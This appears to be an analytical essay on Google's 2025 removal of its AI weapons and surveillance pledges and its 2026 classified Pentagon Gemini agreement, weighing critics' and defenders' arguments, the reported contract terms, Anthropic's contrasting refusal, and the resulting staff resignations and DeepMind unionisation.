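Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and publishes The Batch, defended the change more bluntly. He told an audience of mostly veterans that he was "very glad" about it, according to a TechCrunch report that Kowatek reposted as *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*. Ng asked how an American company could refuse to help service members risking their lives for the country. He also argued that American AI safety depended on competing with China, and that AI drones would "completely revolutionize the battlefield".

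Ng's argument from loyalty is stronger than Google's general remarks about technology because it addresses weapons directly. But it would justify helping only the US military, not the other customers the new principles allow. It also overstates how strict the old policy was, since Google had never ruled out all military work.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, expected the opposite of what Google described. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), she said that removing the pledges erased the work of many people at Google and in activist groups. Worse, she said, Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". The revised principles do not commit Google to the work she predicted, but they no longer include the rule against it.

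In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi said Google could now sell mass surveillance technology, drones for semi-automated strikes, and software that generates targets. Amnesty wanted Google to restore the ban. EPIC, a US privacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced definite commitments with imprecise ones. That objection is fair for the weapons pledge, but the surveillance pledge was also imprecise until Google specified the norms in 2022.

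Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) contained the most useful criticism of the new wording. It pointed out that Google had not explained how its products would "align with" human rights. It also argued that some uses of AI are too risky, and that Google's workers had been able to cite the old rules when they objected to a project. But it overstated some points. The 2018 version had not excluded all AI whose primary purpose was surveillance, and Google had announced support for national security work, not a plan to build weapons. Axios made a similar mistake when it reported that the deleted section had "prohibited military use".

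Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who used to work at Google, had called for governments to prohibit and regulate AI in weapons. According to The Executive Brief's *Geoffrey Hinton says Ukraine made military AI “more complicated”*, he later told NBC News that Russia's war in Ukraine had changed his view and that the relationship between AI and the military was "more complicated" than he used to think. He remained uneasy about the technology. His change of mind gives some support to the geopolitical argument, but it does not show that a company should have no limits.

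US senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch complained in a letter to Google that its blog post had not mentioned the removal (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked whether Google was developing anything that could count as a weapon, and how it would carry out the promised oversight and testing. They also asked Google to promise to consult workers, experts and affected communities before doing anything that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

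### Can a case-by-case test replace a fixed rule?

The 2018 principles required Google to weigh benefits and risks for most projects, and also listed a few things it would not do regardless of the result. The dispute is about whether that list was worth keeping, since Google's critics generally did not object to the weighing itself.

Fixed rules can give bad results. Read strictly, the weapons pledge ruled out both a drone that hunts people and an interceptor that protects a city from missiles, while the balancing test allows Google to treat them differently. The old rules also required considerable judgement, as Maven showed. Weighing benefits against risks can also lead Google to refuse work that was not on its list of excluded applications. Its reviewers turned down credit-scoring deals that were worth pursuing commercially, and its executives held back general-purpose facial recognition.

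Project Nimbus is a less encouraging example, because Google took it on despite its advisers' warnings about human rights. One case does not prove that the balancing test fails with governments, but there are reasons to expect it to work less well with them.

One problem with weighing the benefits and risks of a sale is that Google has to know roughly what the customer will do with the product, and armies and intelligence agencies keep much of that secret. The problem is worse if Google also gives up control over use, as a DeepMind researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said it had in its Pentagon agreement. A rule against building weapons requires less information, because Google knows what it is building. This advantage is mostly limited to custom products. For a general model, a rule about harmful uses would require the same knowledge of the customer as weighing benefits and risks.

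Google also has a financial interest in deciding that a project's benefits outweigh its risks, because it earns money if it proceeds, while most of the harm would fall on other people. National security is a large benefit that is hard to measure, so a reviewer could weight it heavily enough to justify almost any risk. Google has published no scale for comparing the two. A fixed rule removes the temptation to favor proceeding in the cases it covers, but it sometimes forbids a project that would have done good.

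Hassabis answered that Google had the right people to make these decisions, and told Axios that he was "very comfortable" with the company's committees and senior staff. Google said that executives with expertise in responsible AI assessed risks and test results before each launch decision. Good reviewers matter, but Google can move or replace them. In October 2026, the Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* gave Hassabis's own title as DeepMind's chair. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which raised fears about the team's independence and access.

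A written exclusion is also easier for employees and outsiders to invoke. An employee who thought a project was a weapon could point to the 2018 text and argue about what the project was for. Under the 2025 version, the same employee has to argue that executives have misjudged the project's benefits. The employee probably hasn't seen the evidence the executives relied on, and outsiders are in an even weaker position.

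A company's promise can make a change of policy visible, even if it cannot prevent one. Google had to delete the exclusions in public, and within about two weeks it faced critical press coverage and a letter from three senators. If a committee quietly began to give more weight to military benefits, nobody outside the company would know. But the exclusions did not bind Google, which deleted them when it no longer wanted them. That is a good argument for the binding law that Amnesty and Human Rights Watch called for.

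Google could also have kept a narrower rule that banned only lethal autonomous weapons, which would have let it work on missile defence, cyber defence and most other military projects. Hassabis told Axios that he did not think "we should have lethal autonomous weapons", though he added that some countries were building them. The 2025 version contains no such ban, and neither the difficulty of classifying general models nor the existence of shared standards explains why.

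### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios that Google's "values" and "intent" had not changed. Two months later Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked whether he had compromised on DeepMind's old promise to stay out of military work to pursue his larger ambitions for AI. Hassabis said no. He acknowledged that Google had "updated things recently", partly because the world had become more dangerous, and then said: "Nothing's changed about our principles." Unlike his claim about values and intent, this one can be checked against a text.

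He said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". He was right about the balancing test but only half right about law and human rights. Google kept the phrase but replaced the prohibition with a statement that its oversight should align with them.

The seven objectives changed as well as the exclusions. Google dropped its promises of explanation and appeal, and its commitment to judge harmful uses by four factors. These changes weaken a defence he could have made of the rest of the claim, that Google could drop all four exclusions without changing a principle. In 2018 Pichai had announced "seven principles", meaning the seven objectives, and listed the exclusions separately. But Google also treated setting exclusions as part of what the principles were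 for, writing in the introduction to the version in force until 2025 that the AI Principles "work to establish specific application areas we will not pursue".

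## How the revised principles worked in the 2026 Pentagon agreement

Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract to let the military use Gemini on the classified networks it uses for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google and other AI companies in 2025.

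Public knowledge of the terms comes mainly from The Information, a technology news site that cited one anonymous source. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its article in The Jerusalem Post. Other reporting supports the outline. Bloomberg got confirmation of the amendment from Google, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on classified networks. But The Information's account is still the source for the exact wording, on which much of the dispute depends.

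### The reported terms

Four provisions matter most:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system is "not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the US or autonomous weapons, with target selection counted among the latter. The sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".
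- The agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

Any-lawful-use terms prohibit only what the law already prohibits, and US law has few rules on military AI. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that no federal statute addresses autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for AI-assisted surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can already buy Americans' personal data from brokers and use AI to analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, but they cover whom an army may attack in much more detail than the software that helps it choose.

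The second provision may not bind the Pentagon to avoid such uses. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said its wording signals that these uses would be unwelcome but not a breach of contract, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Contract drafters normally write "shall not" or "must not" to prohibit something, while "should not" reads as a recommendation. The lack of a veto supports Bullock's interpretation. A court might still give the sentence some weight because the parties "agree" to it, and unpublished parts of the contract could strengthen or weaken it.

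Even a binding version would leave the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, noted that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between the identification of a target and the order to fire. An officer who approved a drone's mission in the morning might count as overseeing every attack it made that day. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" because an operator without a few seconds to think can end up giving approval without any real review. The grammar also leaves unclear whether the words about human oversight apply to both uses. If they do, the sentence permits domestic mass surveillance as long as someone supervises it properly.

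The duty to adjust filters has a harmless purpose, because commercial models often refuse questions about explosives that a bomb-disposal unit needs answered. But Bullock read the duty broadly, telling Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. On that reading, Google could not use its filters to enforce what the contract only recommends.

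### The terms OpenAI accepted and Anthropic refused

OpenAI had accepted any-lawful-use terms in February, but it seems to have kept more control than Google. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract also guaranteed that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, a guarantee he did not find in Google's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. That evidence is thin because OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other parts might undermine the assurances.

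Anthropic refused to give up its contractual bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

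The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If that view prevails, Google or any other supplier that asks for the kind of control Google gave up may face the same treatment.

Anthropic's model, Claude, was also used in war despite the company's refusal. The Decoder reported that Project Maven, now a product of the software company Palantir, had used Claude in selecting targets in the Iran conflict.

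### Google's case

Google has defended the agreement only briefly. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, it said that offering its commercial models through an application programming interface (API), on "industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security. It also said it still supported a consensus that the two uses of AI the contract discourages require appropriate human oversight. In October it told the BBC that it reviewed public-sector contracts through a consistent process that included compliance with its AI Principles.

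A fuller case starts from democracy, as Hassabis and Manyika's did in 2025. An elected government answers to voters, legislators and courts, while Google's executives answer mainly to shareholders, so the government has the better claim to decide how its armed forces use a tool. This is a good argument against letting a company choose among military missions, but it is weaker against a company that states its limits before a sale, because the government can reject them and buy from someone else. It also assumes that legislators have set rules for the armed forces, but Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any on military AI.

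Google can also argue that it supplies a general product through an interface and is not building a weapon. This argument has some support in the distinction Google has drawn since 2018 between general tools and custom work. But providing access through an interface does not guarantee that Google can see what the customer is doing. Requests to an ordinary API go to the provider's servers, where the provider can check for misuse. On a classified network, they presumably stay inside systems that few Google employees may enter. The duty to adjust filters also makes the product less standard than "commercial" suggests.

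Google's rivals had accepted similar terms. Nolan listed OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, so the Pentagon would still have had AI if Google had refused. But Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, said that not relying on one vendor was a priority, which suggests that another strong supplier was worth having. Every supplier can also argue that the others would provide AI anyway. The treatment of Anthropic better explains why Google signed, since refusal carried a serious business risk, but that risk does not show that the agreement's benefits outweighed the risks to other people.

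### The drone contest Google left

Two months earlier, Google had dropped out of a different military project, a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It told the government of its withdrawal on 11 February, after its proposal had been among the successful ones. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records reviewed for Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* notes that Google officially cited a lack of resources.

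Google's withdrawal is the best evidence that its reviews can still stop a military project without a list of exclusions. The 2018 weapons pledge might have ruled out software for commanding attack drones, whereas the 2025 version required reviewers to judge the benefits and risks. They seem to have done so seriously, even with a large prize at stake. However, the records do not establish that the review alone caused the withdrawal, and Google had already submitted a proposal by then. The public learned about the review only because Bloomberg obtained the records.

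Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal. So Google declined a custom military project that Anthropic was willing to attempt, but accepted contract terms that Anthropic refused. Google's two decisions are consistent if its main concern is what it builds itself, but harder to reconcile if its concern is what happens to people, because an army could also use a general model to help select targets.

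### Can Google weigh uses it cannot see?

Secrecy makes the balancing test hard to apply to military work. More than 600 employees warned Pichai in a letter that if Google accepted classified work, its representatives could not know how the military was using the technology. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto and "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon deployed its AI. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) excerpts the BBC report.

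Google could reply that the balancing test requires only a forecast, so it doesn't need a record of every use. A company that sells trucks to an army can reasonably guess what the army will do with them without knowing where each one will go. Google could likewise estimate how much good Gemini would do in translation, logistics and cyber defence, and weigh that against the risk of misuse.

The reply works better for a truck than for a general AI model. Gemini might summarise emails or propose targets, and the overall balance depends heavily on how often the military uses it for targeting and how carefully people check the results. Those facts are the most likely to be secret. Google would also struggle to correct a bad forecast. If its reviewers approved the agreement on the assumption that officers would check every target, and the officers stopped, the reviewers would probably never find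 out.

The 2025 version also commits Google to monitoring, feedback and "appropriate human oversight". These commitments continue after a sale, so one good forecast is not enough to meet them. Google could argue that the Pentagon supplies the oversight, which the word "appropriate" allows, but the principles would then add little to the Pentagon's own rules once the agreement is in force.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to get Google to ask for better terms. He wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he had drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. Relatively junior colleagues gave the proposal an initial review, but the senior staff never responded. The Pentagon might well have rejected such terms, as it had rejected Anthropic's.

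### DeepMind's older promises

Turner's case against the agreement rests on two promises made before the 2025 revision of the principles. Hassabis has said that the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google ruled out using the lab's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". In 2018, DeepMind pledged not to take part in or "support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also signed that pledge. Turner argued that the signatories should explain how staying at Google was consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer held to it, or quit.

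The agreement conflicts more plainly with the 2014 condition, because DeepMind builds Gemini and the Pentagon is using it for military purposes. But Google had abandoned that promise years earlier by selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces through its cloud business.

The 2018 pledge is narrower, and whether Google's agreement breaks it depends on the word "support". One can reply to Turner that permitting a use is not supporting it. Google sells a general model, the contract discourages its use in autonomous weapons without oversight, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon has put Gemini in such a weapon. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. If permitting a use counted as supporting it, most companies that sell computers to armies would be supporting autonomous weapons.

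Turner answers that Google signed away its ability to restrict uses while supplying a military that wants autonomous weapons. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon had not ruled out fully autonomous ones. This makes Google more responsible than an ordinary computer seller, but signing the agreement is still not a clear breach of the pledge. Adjusting Gemini's filters so that it could select targets for an autonomous weapon would be a much clearer breach, because Google would be helping with that use. The contract seems to oblige Google to give such help if the use is lawful, and Google might not know what the adjustment was for.

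Turner was also "comfortable guessing" that Dean never threatened to quit, because otherwise the contract would have contained some binding limits. That inference is weak because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on such limits and might have refused them whatever Dean did. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, while Google stayed publicly silent.

Dean left Google in August 2026, on the same day that it announced Hassabis's move from chief executive of DeepMind to chair. ZURB, a design company that publishes a newsletter on AI, attributed their split with Google to a disagreement over research and products. No public evidence ties Dean's departure to the Pentagon agreement. The later move of DeepMind's AI responsibility team to global affairs is more closely connected to the principles, because it affects people who help apply them, but it came after the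 agreement and cannot explain how Google reviewed the agreement.

### The staff response

The employees' letter asked Pichai to reject all classified work, a broader demand than a ban on weapons. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the agreement on the day it received the letter. It later told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. But a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had never clearly told staff about the deal and that many colleagues did not know about it. The researcher said the letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures.

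Several people resigned over the following months. Turner left on 9 June. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director was leaving over the military contracts. Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from DeepMind in October. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently, and objected to Google's work for both the Israeli military and the Pentagon.

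The 2026 protest was smaller and had less effect than the one that helped to end Google's part in Maven in 2018, for several reasons. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Liguori's contract also barred her for life from criticising the company. Fear of retaliation probably keeps some objectors quiet, so the number of signatures may understate the opposition.

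Google also had more to lose in 2026, which may be the more important difference. In 2018 it could let a small contract expire, and it faced no threat like the one Anthropic later did. In 2026 the Pentagon was pressing the whole industry to accept the same terms. OpenAI's experience suggests that staff pressure can still have some effect when customers join in. After staff dissent and boycotts of ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

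DeepMind's British staff are trying to regain influence through a union. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind had backed unionizing in a vote, but the vote did not cover all staff and the union gave no membership figure. The workers want Google to restore the weapons and surveillance pledges, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Restoring the pledges would probably not stop the Pentagon agreement, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people. An independent body with access to contracts, or a right to refuse work, could have more effect.

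In May, Google declined to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November, the unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which drew on a WIRED report. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

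The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it would cover 1,200 staff. She argued that they have unusual power because their skills are scarce, and reported that DeepMind was looking to amend its lifelong ban on criticism after Liguori made the ban public. A current employee was less optimistic, telling the BBC that people at the start of their careers could replace those who leave. DeepMind argues that even if the unions win, they may bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies staff work on. British law partly supports that argument, since the statutory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to discuss more.
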